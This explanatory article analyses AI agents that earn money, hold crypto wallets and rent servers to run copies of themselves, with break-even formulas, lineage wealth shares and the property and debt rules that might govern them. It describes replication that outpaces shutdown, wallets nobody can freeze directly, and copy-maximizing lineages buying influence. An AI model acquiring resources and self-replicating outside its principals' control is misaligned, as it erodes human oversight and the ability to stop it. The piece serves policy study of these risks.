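# AI agents that pay for their own copies, and the property and debt rules that decide which lineages gain wealth

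## What it means for an AI agent to pay for its own copies

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act through software. It can browse websites, write and run programs and, if someone gives it access to an account, spend money. Because the agent is itself a program and computing power is for sale by the hour, an agent with money can rent a server and run its own program on it. This creates a copy, another running instance of the agent that can also earn, spend and copy itself.

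Unlike a person, an AI agent can spend its wealth on more copies of itself. Laws about who may hold money, how it passes on and who pays which debts therefore affect which agents become numerous as well as which become rich. An agent's owned capital is the money and other assets that it controls and may spend on its own goals.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) said that no AI system yet sustained itself fully in this way, but described such a system as a near-term possibility.

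### The earning-and-copying loop

An agent first earns income by trading or by selling something online, such as freelance work or articles. The money goes into a cryptocurrency wallet, an account that anyone with its secret key can spend from. The agent uses this money to pay for the language model that does its thinking, other software tools, servers, storage, and transaction fees. It keeps a reserve for weeks when income is low. If income covers these costs, the agent no longer needs a human sponsor.

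Suppose it does better than that, and its savings grow to exceed the copy cost, which is what the agent must spend to start one copy, excluding the copy's running costs. The agent then rents another server through the provider's ordinary interface, transfers its code, settings and memory, and starts the program. Any assets it gives the new copy at the start are the copy's endowment. The copy looks for work. If it earns more than it costs to run, it saves and eventually starts copies of its own.

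Qu and colleagues call this reproduction rather than scaling. A web shop that adds ten servers on a busy day has scaled up, but none of those servers has a budget or can order another server. A copy in the loop above has its own budget and can order more copies. Shutting down one instance therefore does not necessarily end the lineage, as long as new instances start faster than anyone can remove them.

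### Why this counts as reproduction

Natural selection requires individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that affect how many offspring each individual has. A small experiment in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) meets all three conditions. Its programs are far simpler than language-model agents. Each one shares media files from a rented server, holds a Bitcoin wallet, and every twelve hours applies a short list of rules to decide whether to renew its lease or pay for a child.

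Each program also has a caution number that sets how many days of rent it must have left after paying for a child, from 81 days for the least cautious to 114 for the most cautious. The child receives 40 percent of the Bitcoin left after the parent has paid for the child's server, and it inherits the parent's caution number with a small random change. In a simulation of 510 days, less cautious programs had children about 50 percent more often than cautious ones while income was coming in. The designers had expected cautious programs to make up for this by dying less often when income stopped, but that did not happen.

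This is weaker evidence that reckless programs win than it may seem. The simulation offered each program ten times its rent, partly to offset payments that the test network lost, and the pauses in income were short, so rash spending seldom had time to do harm. The fast breeders did not take over either. By day 450 the low-caution group made up about 40 percent of the living programs and the high-caution group about 43 percent. The experiment does establish that money, a copying rule and an inherited trait are enough to start selection, without any intelligence.

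Copying can be nearly exact, but language-model agents would still vary because developers give them different models, goals and instructions, and each agent then collects its own memories. Even exact copying would not stop evolution, as Bostrom (2004) explains in *The Future of Human Evolution*. If the starting population already contains some types that multiply faster, perfect copying lets those types spread unchanged.

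### How it differs from having children

Human reproduction is slow compared with copying software. Bostrom notes that a couple can produce about one child a year, and the child needs about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, whereas a copy starts as an adult. Hanson (1994) similarly pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* that nobody has to raise a copied upload (a software model of an individual human brain) or train it for a profession. Starting another instance of a program can take minutes, and Bostrom thought that a population of digital minds free to copy themselves might double in days or less.

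The main limit on such a population's growth is money for hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that manufacturers can keep building computers as long as each machine's output covers the cost of making it. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Hanson named politics as the other limit, meaning how hard people would try to stop the copying.

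Inheritance also works differently for AI agents. Much human wealth changes hands at death, which is when inheritance law and estate taxes apply. An agent can repeatedly give part of its money to copies and keep working with the rest. It may never die, so rules triggered by death may never apply to it.

People also rarely try to have as many children as they can. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted the most offspring would donate constantly to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. An agent's wish to copy itself depends on its training and instructions, and could be absent or very strong. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could get a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They expect societies would soon restrict reproduction, perhaps through bonds or quotas.

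### Copies that someone else pays for

AI companies already run large numbers of identical instances at once, but almost none of this is reproduction in the sense above. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user accepts an offer of faster home internet and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself to do the job. In an arrangement like that, the customer or the company pays for the computing. The copies keep no earnings, and their number rises and falls with demand. Any profit belongs to the company, which decides whether to spend it on more computing power or on dividends.

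The two kinds of copy differ in who keeps the money left over after the bills and who decides whether it goes into another copy. If the agent does both, the copies are self-funded. Mixed cases are likely. For example, a developer might release an agent that pays for its own copies and sends back a share of what each one earns. Qu and colleagues expect such arrangements to come early because they reward the developer.

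### Counting heads and counting money

An agent and all the copies descended from it form a lineage. We can measure how well a lineage is doing by its headcount share, which is its fraction of all running copies, or by its wealth share, which is its fraction of all wealth. The two shares can diverge very quickly.

Take a world with two lineages, A and B, each starting as one agent with $1,000, and let the copy cost be $100. The first agent in A spends $900 on nine copies. The first agent in B spends $100 on one copy and saves the rest. Counting the original agents along with their copies, the position is now this:

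| Lineage | Running copies | Headcount share | Wealth | Wealth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 83% | $100 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 17% | $900 | 90% |

A has most of the population and B has most of the money. Which lineage ends up richer depends on what copies earn. Suppose neither lineage copies again and B's savings earn nothing. If each copy clears $30 a month after its running costs, A has $1,300 and B has $1,140 after four months, so the copies were a good investment. If each copy clears only $2 a month, A needs more than four years to catch up. If ten near-identical workers compete for the same jobs until they clear nothing, A never catches up.

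So heavy copying is a mistake only when another use of the money would earn more. A lineage that keeps copying even then is a copy-maximizing lineage. These lineages are the hard case for anyone writing rules, because they may end up with many copies whether or not they grow rich.

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". An outcompeted group may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its shares of the world's population and wealth keep falling. Humans living beside fast-growing lineages of agents could end up in the second position even if no one takes anything from them.

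### Owning money and merely controlling it

A person with legal title to money can ask a court to protect it, for instance by making a thief return it or by enforcing a contract. Control is only the practical ability to spend the money. Humans who have one usually have the other, but AI agents often would not. Anyone with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it, because the wallet does not check identity. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, yet in the earning loop they describe, access to money depends entirely on keys.

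Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between owning assets and controlling them. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents with their own wallets and digital identities, describes them as "capable of owning assets", although a wallet alone gives them control rather than ownership.

An agent can pay for its own copies with money it controls, even if it doesn't legally own that money. The file-sharing programs of Dogariu and Pouwelse legally own nothing, and they don't need to, because they rent from a server marketplace that takes Bitcoin through a software interface. A law that only refuses to let AI agents own property would therefore not stop them from buying copies wherever sellers accept such payments. It would also leave money in circulation with no clear owner for a victim to sue. Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal duties to the assets themselves, so that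 authorities could freeze or seize an agent's funds. They also observe that nobody can switch off a wallet on the payment network itself, so a freeze would presumably have to work through the businesses that take the agent's money.

### Where the idea comes from

Most of the economic reasoning predates any software that could have acted on it. In Hanson's 1994 essay, an uploaded contract lawyer considers an offer to make a copy of her that would start without her job or possessions. Hanson supposes that she agrees if the copy's wages, plus interest on its endowment, would pay for a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the endowment can be negative, so that the copy starts out owing money for its hardware. Uploads who accept this reasoning keep copying themselves, and wages fall towards the lowest level that any of them will take.

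Hanson expected selection over many generations to favour lineages that get the best long-term return on their money, whether they put it into copies, skills or leisure. Those who "go wild in copying" would be the most numerous at first but later lose both population and wealth. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, added the market for computing power. Copying continues until the falling wage meets the price of hardware, when even a slightly more productive lineage can outbid the others for machines. Shulman also thought a lineage could profit if its members agreed to limit their numbers, because this would keep up the price of their skills.

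Later work extended the argument from copied humans to digital minds in general, and was more pessimistic. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that unregulated evolution would hand control to whatever is "most reproductively fit in the very short run". This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's forecast that short-run breeders lose. The difference seems to depend on who pays for a copy that earns too little. Hanson's uploads live on wages, savings and loans, and a copy that cannot pay loses its hardware. Bostrom and Shulman also consider basic incomes and votes, which a lineage could collect for each copy, however little the copies earned. Neither text includes a formal model that tests its claim.

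The 2026 papers use software that holds a wallet as their example, instead of the uploaded lawyer in the older essays. They are more concrete about payments, servers and liability, but cover less about which lineages would end up rich.

### The choices for a rule-maker

Bostrom observed that laws and institutions partly determine which types are fit. Property law can help determine which AI agents are fit because, as Arbel and colleagues argue, every agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals. Before choosing a rule, a drafter has to know when a copy pays for itself and which lineages gain wealth once copies do.

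Property rules first have to specify whether a human, the agent, or some legal body between them holds the property. One such body is the A-corp, a proposed company that humans would own and AI systems would run. The rules also have to specify how property is divided among copies. Under separate accounts, each copy owns only what it receives at the start and what it earns. Under a common pool, all copies pay into one fund and draw on it. Either system might add per-head claims, which each copy has simply because it exists, so a lineage with more copies would get more money.

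The rules must also settle who owes a copy's debts. If only the copy that took a loan or caused a harm must pay, a lineage can have copies that own almost nothing take its risks. Letting creditors reach the assets of the whole lineage prevents this, but it makes careful copies pay for careless ones. Finally, the rules must set what an agent has to pay or set aside before it may start a copy. The test for each rule is whether a copy-maximizing lineage could end up with most of the wealth under it.

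## Working out whether a copy pays for itself

An agent that buys a copy gets its money back only if the copy earns more than it costs to run, and keeps doing so until the surplus covers the price of starting it. The calculation needs four numbers: the copy's earnings, its running cost, its starting price, and how long it is likely to last.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues begin with a single agent that has no copies. It pays its own way when

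expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + retries

Both sides of the condition cover the same period, such as a week. Expected revenue is an average over good and bad weeks, so an agent can meet the condition and still go broke in a bad month if it has no reserve.

Inference is the cost of running the agent's language model. Providers usually charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), and the bill depends heavily on the model. MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, costs about a dollar an hour in some configurations, according to Qu and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model from Anthropic, is at the expensive end. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it, each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*), or about $35 an hour.

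Tools are outside services that charge for use, such as a data feed. Qu and colleagues also count paid access to language models as a tool, so anyone filling in the numbers should avoid counting the same model bill twice. Server costs are rent for computers and storage. The file-sharing programs of Dogariu and Pouwelse each rent a 400-gigabyte server for €98 a month, or €3.27 a day. Transaction fees are what a cryptocurrency network charges to move money, and they matter most for an agent that earns in very small amounts.

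The cost of retries is the money spent on failed attempts, and it is easy to underestimate. If clients accept one job in four, each paid job has to cover the cost of four attempts.

The condition leaves out human help, taxes, and freelance website commissions. If a developer fixes bugs and opens accounts for free, the agent will look more self-sufficient than it is.

### Adding the price of a copy

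An agent that exactly breaks even can survive, but it never saves enough to copy itself. Suppose a copy costs 200 to start, earns 12 a day and costs 10 a day to run. Each day it also has a 1 percent chance of failing for good, perhaps because a thief empties its wallet or the marketplace where it works bans it. The calculation then goes like this:

1. The copy clears 12 − 10 = 2 a day.
2. With a 1 percent daily chance of failing, it lasts 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 days on average.
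3. Over its lifetime it clears 2 × 100 = 200 on average.
4. Another copy costs 200, so the lifetime surplus pays for 200 ÷ 200 = 1 further copy.

This last figure is the reproduction number, the average number of further copies that one copy's lifetime surplus can pay for. In general,

reproduction number = (daily earnings − daily running cost) ÷ (daily chance of failing × copy cost)

A lineage can grow out of its own earnings if each copy earns enough, on average, to pay for more than one new copy. If the average is exactly one, copies only replace themselves. If it is below one, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the lineage eventually dies out unless it has savings to spend or someone keeps adding money.

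The four inputs do not matter equally. The next table changes one at a time by 10 percent and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Starting value | Reproduction number if 10% worse | Reproduction number if 10% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily earnings | 12 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Daily running cost | 10 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Copy cost | 200 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Daily chance of failing | 1% | 0.91 | 1.11 |

Earnings and running cost matter so much because the copy keeps only 2 of the 12 it earns each day. A 10 percent pay cut takes away 1.20 of that 2, or 60 percent. If the copy earned 30 a day, the same percentage cut would lower its reproduction number by only 15 percent. So once competition has narrowed margins, small changes in pay or in the price of computing decide whether a lineage grows.

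If all surplus goes into new copies, the population's daily growth rate is each copy's daily surplus divided by the cost of a new copy, minus the daily chance that a copy fails. With earnings of 13 a day, that is 3 ÷ 200 − 1%, or 0.5% a day, and the population doubles in about 139 days. With earnings of 15, it doubles in about 47 days. To double every week, each copy would have to earn about 33 a day, more than three times its running cost of 10. Digital populations could therefore double within days, as Bostrom suggests they might, only if copies were very profitable or very cheap to make.

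### Lost savings, bad luck and the first month's rent

The formula assumes that a copy's savings are not lost when the copy fails. If they are lost, each copy must save the full 200 on its own. At 2 a day this takes 100 days, and only about 37 percent of copies last that long. Including those that last long enough to buy more than one, each copy buys an average of 0.58 further copies instead of 1. Earnings would have to rise from 12 to about 12.90 to bring the average back to 1. The result therefore depends on who receives a failed copy's money. Dogariu and Pouwelse avoided most of this loss by having each server send its remaining Bitcoin to the richest surviving server shortly before its own lease ran out.

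Some failures are also reversible. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent running on a blockchain freezes when its wallet is empty, and that anyone can revive it later by topping up the wallet. The 1 percent in the example should include only permanent failures, because a frozen copy that is revived costs its lineage only some weeks of income.

A lineage can also die out through bad luck, even when its copies more than pay for themselves on average. Suppose savings vanish with the copy, and earnings are high enough that the reproduction number is 1.5. A lineage that starts from one copy with no savings still dies out two times in three, because so many copies fail before they have bought another. If ten such copies start at once, the chance that all ten lines die out is under 2 percent. A lineage that is already rich or has many copies can survive a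 run of failures that would end a new lineage with the same skills.

A new copy also needs an endowment, because it has bills to pay before its first income arrives. In the server experiment, almost the entire price of a child is prepaid rent. The parent buys the child 30 days on a server, then shares its remaining Bitcoin with it. A parent with the middle caution setting must also keep 90 days of rent for itself. Dogariu and Pouwelse calculate that it therefore needs about 160 days of rent, or some €520, before it can have a child whose first month costs €98. The endowment stays in the lineage, so it isn't a loss, but the parent must wait until it has saved enough.

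It also means that copying was nearly free in this case. When a copy costs almost nothing, even a tiny surplus gives a very large reproduction number, and the only thing left to work out is how long the surplus lasts once everyone starts copying.

### What happens as copies multiply

The example so far keeps earnings and costs constant. This is reasonable for one more copy but wrong for thousands, because they would compete for the same customers and computers.

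Suppose 100 copies are running, and each earns 16 a day and costs 10 a day to run. Every further 100 copies lower each copy's daily earnings by 0.75 and raise its daily running cost by 0.25. Making a copy still costs 200, and each copy still has a 1 percent chance of failing each day.

| Running copies | Earnings per copy | Running cost per copy | Surplus per copy | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
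| 100 | 16.00 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 14.50 | 10.50 | 4.00 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 13.00 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 600 | 12.25 | 11.25 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

Growth stops at 500 copies. If the population overshoots to 600, copies fail faster than earnings can pay to replace them, and the population falls back. In the long run, each copy's daily earnings settle at the daily running cost plus the daily chance of failing times the cost of starting a copy, here 11 + 0.01 × 200 = 13. If starting a copy cost nothing, earnings would fall to the running cost.

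By then most of the benefit has gone to customers, who pay 13 for work that used to cost 16, and to the owners of computers, who collect 11 where they used to collect 10. The 500 copies together clear 1,000 a day and spend all of it on replacing the five copies that fail. If one lineage owned every copy, it would do best to stop at 250, where it would have 625 a day left after replacements. Shulman thought a lineage could profit from this kind of restraint, but it works only if no other lineage can supply the missing 250 copies.

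A copy-maximizing lineage that has to fund itself from what its copies earn would make only slightly more copies than an ordinary investor. An investor who could earn 20 percent a year elsewhere would want a surplus of about 2.11 per copy and would stop at 489 copies, while the lineage would go on to 500. The gap is small because the copies last only 100 days, and having to earn back their price that quickly matters far more than a year's interest. The gap would be wider for copies that last many years.

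It would also be wider if the lineage had savings or a sponsor. The lineage could then start copies that never earn back their price, and push everyone's pay below the cost of replacing a copy for as long as the money lasted. Careful lineages would have to wait this out or leave the market.

### What the economists assume about scarce resources

The result depends on whether suppliers can produce more of whatever copies use up. Three pieces of economic work treat this differently.

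In Hanson's growth model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), computers at first raise human wages by making people more productive in the jobs they still do. Once computers can do most jobs, nobody will pay a worker more than the price of a computer that does the same work, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. Total output grows far faster because the number of workers grows very quickly. Hanson assumes the fall in computer prices rather than explaining it. In terms of the table, running cost drops every year and earnings drop with it. A copy that pays for itself today must later compete with cheaper copies, so an agent that expects this should want its money back quickly.

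In Shulman and Bostrom's account, manufacturers can keep building computers as long as it is profitable, so computers are scarce only while factories catch up. During a rush to copy, rents could rise well above the cost of production and halt copying until new machines arrived. In the longer run, copying would be limited by inputs that are harder to manufacture, such as land and sites for power plants.

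Korinek, in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), describes both humans and AI agents as using up scarce resources and supplying something to the economy. Copies therefore do not need human customers. Agents can buy from other agents, and Korinek argues that an economy made up only of agents could go on producing and consuming. Copies could then keep earning even if humans ran out of money or of things to want. But humans and agents would bid for the same electricity and land, and if supply could not keep up, costs would rise for humans as well as copies.

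Which input is scarce matters to a rule-maker because it determines who ends up with the money. If computers are easy to make, customers get most of the gain through low prices, but if electricity or land is the bottleneck, its owners get most of it. Either way the copies keep very little, so a lineage that owns only copies will have a large share of the population and a small share of the wealth. A lineage that had bought the scarce resource early would be much better off. None of this holds if copies receive money simply for existing, because copying could then continue even if earnings fell below running cost.

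### Checking the condition against real systems

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the blockchain project Phala Network developed and which launched in 2024, came closest to letting AI agents breed on a real market. Hu and Fangting describe agents that run on language models, have their own wallets and social-media accounts, and launch cryptocurrency tokens to pay for their upkeep. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that an agent could have two children once its token's "fully diluted valuation" (the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist) reached 500,000.

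A valuation is very different from a surplus, since an agent that tried to sell a large part of its tokens would push the price down and could never have turned the whole valuation into cash. Buyers also paid largely because they hoped to resell at a higher price. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) attributes the selection pressure to markets and online attention. An agent on Spore.fun could therefore reproduce without doing any work that covered its bills, as long as people found it exciting.

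Humans stayed involved throughout. They bought the tokens, and holders of the parent's token voted on the purpose and characteristics of its children. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* shows three generations. Hu and Fangting report that some agents survived and others went extinct under market pressure, and that descendants came to behave differently from one another. They give no income or costs for any agent, so we can't calculate a reproduction number. Spore.fun is good evidence that agents with wallets can found lineages, but it provides hardly any that their copies paid for themselves.

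Truth Terminal had far more money but no copies. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, set up the chatbot in 2024 and gave it an account on X. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October an anonymous person created a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, which the chatbot promoted, and admirers sent coins to its wallet. At the peak, GOAT was worth more than $1 billion in total, and the chatbot's holdings were worth over $1 million. The price later collapsed, but the account stayed active. Ayrey controlled the wallet and vetted what the chatbot posted.

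A million dollars would pay a running cost of $10 a day for more than 270 years, so Truth Terminal met the break-even condition many times over. But we can learn little about copying from it, because its income came from a gift and a speculative windfall that both depended on its novelty. A second, identical chatbot would not have attracted another $50,000. The formula should use the next copy's earnings, which may be close to zero for a famous agent.

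*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an earlier experiment, a program that ran in 2022 on a test version of the Ethereum network, where coins have no market value.

### The server experiment's accounts

Dogariu and Pouwelse give the only detailed accounts, which come from two simulated runs. The prices were realistic, but nobody spent real money and no customer paid.

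In the first, the original server received €10,000 and no server earned anything. The fleet grew to 33 servers, all started within the first 25 days. The first death was on day 49 and the last on day 153. At €3.27 a day, €10,000 buys 3,061 days of server time, which is exactly what the 33 servers used in total.

The reproduction number in this run was zero because there was no surplus. The fleet still grew 33-fold as it divided a fixed sum into smaller and smaller parts. For almost a month, an observer who counted only servers would have thought the lineage was thriving. Anyone monitoring real agents would need to see their income as well as their numbers.

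The second run was the 510-day simulation described earlier. Its income was set at ten times the rent, but roughly half the payments got lost, so each server received about four or five times its rent while the income was on. The workstation could not handle many more than 60 servers, so Dogariu and Pouwelse stopped the income whenever the fleet reached 60 and restarted it when the fleet had shrunk to 40. The run had 268 births and 190 deaths, and reached at least eight generations after the first server. It ended because the workstation crashed, with 80 servers still alive.

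A person set up the first server by hand, and the designers could change the program on every server by publishing an update. Otherwise the servers paid their rent and created child servers without human help.

Most of the servers did badly even with this generous income. The median lifespan was 60 days, and about 160 of the 270 servers lasted less than 80. Payments varied at random, and the fleet survived because a few servers received a lot early on, which let them produce a child server, keep most of their money and soon produce another. A lineage can therefore do well on average even when the typical copy leaves no offspring, and a drafter who looked only at typical copies would underestimate how fast the lineage can grow.

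The experiment can't show whether such servers would find paying customers, and Dogariu and Pouwelse leave the question open. Keeping the fleet at its usual size would cost about €63,000 a year. Its storage costs €241 per terabyte a month, about ten times the commercial price, because each server pays the retail rate for a small machine. With file-sharing, someone who has finished a download also has no reason to pay for it. The most likely customers are people who want material they can't get elsewhere. Unless enough of them will pay €3.27 a day per server, the fleet will fail, as the first run did.

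### What agents can earn from ordinary work

Little evidence exists on how much money agents have earned from customers or readers. Qu and colleagues mention one agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. They don't report its costs. If the agent had run around the clock and its model had cost a dollar an hour, the week's total would have been $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. At $35 an hour, the total would have been nearly $6,000.

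There is much better evidence on whether agents can do work that people pay for. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project paid a human $200 for 11.5 hours of work, while a few large projects raise the average payment to $632.60.

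Success rates have risen quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025 and about 16 percent in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a release on 9 November 2026 that raised the best score to 41.3 percent. The same announcement lists 21.3 percent for the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

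The expected pay for one attempt is the success rate times the price. The testers limited what an agent could spend on each project, at first to $30. By July 2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last row of this table uses the Fable 5 limit for Fable 5.2, which is an assumption.

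| Agent or model | Success rate | Expected pay, average project | Expected pay, median project | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 | $150 (assumed) |

If agents spent up to the limit, only the newest model would make a clear profit on the average project, and it would still lose money on the median one. Actual costs are probably lower, because the testers chose limits that most projects would not reach. The estimate of expected pay also assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This is plausible, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer, but it didn't test for price directly.

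An agent that got one average project a day on these terms would clear $111 a day. With the earlier example's copy cost of 200, now in dollars, and its 1 percent chance of failing, the agent's reproduction number would be about 56. Nothing like this has happened, so something outside the test must be holding agents back.

Finding clients is an obvious candidate. Each agent in the index gets a finished brief and all the files, and doesn't have to compete for the job or persuade anyone to pay. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) similarly argues that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that a high score would not mean an agent could do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models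 on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Agents are also poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it to match human reviewers on older models. On newer models, it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans accepted 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, where humans accepted 8.3 percent. An agent that relied on a judge like this to choose jobs would expect two or three times the income it got, and might buy copies based on that forecast.

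The index's money figures don't establish whether a copy pays for itself either. Its "dollars earned" figure is the total that human freelancers charged for the projects an agent completed, though nobody paid the agent that money. Its "cost savings" figure counts a failed project as zero savings, but a self-funded agent would have to pay for the failed attempt.

Prices would not stay where they are. If Fable 5.2 spends $150 on each attempt and succeeds 41.3 percent of the time, each accepted project costs it about $363. A human at $200 is still cheaper for the median project. On larger projects, agents could undercut humans and then each other, until the price of a project that used to pay $633 fell towards $363. Opus 5.5 succeeds about half as often, but if it needs only $50 an attempt, each accepted project costs it about $235. On work that both models can do, Opus agents could charge less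 than Fable's cost and still make money, and a lineage that had put its savings into Fable copies would no longer earn them back.

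## Working out which lineage gains wealth

A lineage's share of wealth rises when its total wealth grows faster than that of the other lineages combined. A lineage that is losing money because its copies no longer earn back their price can therefore still gain share if other lineages are doing worse, and one whose copies all earn back their price can lose share if the others grow faster.

### The wealth-share equation

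Count a lineage's wealth as its cash, its investments and its copies, with each copy valued at the surplus its owner can expect from it. Over one period, such as a year, this wealth grows by the return it earns, less whatever the lineage spends on goals other than getting richer:

growth = return − spending on other goals

Both terms are percentages of the lineage's wealth, so a lineage that earns 10 percent and spends 3 percent grows at 7 percent. Its wealth share then changes like this:

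new share = old share × (1 + its growth) ÷ (1 + average growth)

A lineage's share of total wealth rises whenever its wealth grows faster than the average, whatever its goals are. The average weights each lineage by its wealth. If two lineages each hold half the wealth and grow at 10 and 6 percent, the average is 8 percent, and the faster lineage's share rises from 50 percent to 50 × 1.10 ÷ 1.08, or 50.9 percent.

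Copying affects the result only through return and spending. A copy that costs 200 and brings in a surplus worth 260 raises the return. If the surplus is worth only 150, the lineage has in effect invested 150 and spent 50 on having one more copy. The number of copies does not appear in the equation, but a law can add it by paying each copy just for existing. A law that lets a lineage leave its losses with creditors raises that lineage's return.

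The return has to be the rate at which wealth compounds. When results vary, this rate is lower than the average return. A lineage whose wealth is equally likely to rise by 60 percent or fall by 50 percent each period gains 5 percent on average. But one good period and one bad one multiply its wealth by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so over time its wealth shrinks by about 11 percent a period. Lineages of near-identical copies are more exposed to such losses than most, because one change in the market can put every copy out of work at once.

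### Growth at 10 percent against 6 percent

Suppose lineages A and B each start with 100, pay the same price for a copy, and reinvest everything they earn. A keeps 10 percent of its wealth in copies and earns 10 percent a period on everything it owns. B keeps 80 percent of its wealth in copies, which return only 5 percent because it has run out of well-paid work for them. The rest of B's wealth earns 10 percent, so B earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percent overall.

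| Periods | Wealth of A | Wealth of B | B's wealth share | B's headcount share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 89% |
| 10 | 259 | 179 | 41% | 85% |
| 20 | 673 | 321 | 32% | 79% |
| 50 | 11,739 | 1,842 | 14% | 56% |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 33,930 | 2% | 16% |

After 20 periods, B has less than a third of the wealth but almost four-fifths of the copies. B keeps its majority of the copies for 56 periods because it turns much more of its wealth into copies than A does. It then loses that majority because it buys copies out of a shrinking share of the total wealth.

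B's wealth would follow the same path if B earned 10 percent and gave 4 percent to charity. In the equation, overspending on copies has the same effect as spending on anything else a lineage cares about. This will matter for humans and agents that look after them.

### When copying is the best investment

If copies return 15 percent while other investments still return 10 percent, then with the same split as before, B earns 14 percent and A earns 10.5 percent. After 20 periods B has 1,374 and A has 737, so B holds 65 percent of their combined wealth.

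In this world, A is making a mistake. A lineage that cared only about profit would buy as many copies as B and get rich at the same rate. A regulator watching B and the profit-seeking lineage spend could not tell which one wanted copies for their own sake.

An investor and a copy-maximizing lineage make different choices only when one more copy would earn less than the money would earn elsewhere. Copying past that point may cost little, as in the earlier example, where the investor stopped at 489 copies and a self-funded copy-maximizing lineage stopped at 500.

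Even a lineage that overshoots by a lot takes time to lose its head start. If the boom ends after 20 periods and returns go back to 10 percent for A and 6 percent for B, B stays richer than A for another 16 periods. A copy-maximizing lineage could therefore do most of its damage, or buy most of its influence, with money it made while copying was sensible.

### The most patient household

Economists have studied a similar contest among households that differ in how much they save. In 1928 Frank Ramsey guessed that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this. In the only state of the model that can last unchanged, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

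A household is more patient here if it will keep its savings at a lower return. Suppose one household wants at least 3 percent a year and another wants at least 5. While capital is scarce, it earns more than 5 percent and both households save. Their saving makes capital plentiful, so the return falls. Once it drops below 5 percent, the impatient household starts to spend its savings, while the patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 3 percent and it owns all the capital.

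Becker's households live forever and cannot borrow. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, explain that Truman Bewley allowed borrowing in 1982 and got a harsher result, in which impatient households' consumption falls to zero. These households can borrow against their future wages, and eventually they owe all of those wages to creditors. A lineage of agents that borrowed against its copies' future earnings could end up the same way, with every copy working for the lineage's creditors.

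Whether an economy reaches Becker's final state can depend on how often households can adjust their saving. Mitra and Sorger proved that it always does if households can adjust at every instant. If households decide once a period, as in Becker's own version, impatient ones still run out of capital again and again, but economists have found a case where they keep building some up in between. In another case, even the most patient household repeatedly falls back to zero capital.

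A copy-maximizing lineage resembles the impatient household in Becker's model, since it gives up future wealth for something it wants now. But the model has a fixed number of workers, while a lineage that doubles its copies collects twice as many wages. This should help it only briefly if competition pushes each copy's pay down towards its running cost. Even with a million copies, a lineage whose copies each earn barely more than they cost to run is still close to Becker's household without capital.

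### Which investors survive

Becker's model leaves out bad judgement, because everyone in it is certain about the future. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley asked which investors keep their wealth when some of them are wrong. Their *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) explains the mechanism with an example that works like repeated betting on a coin.

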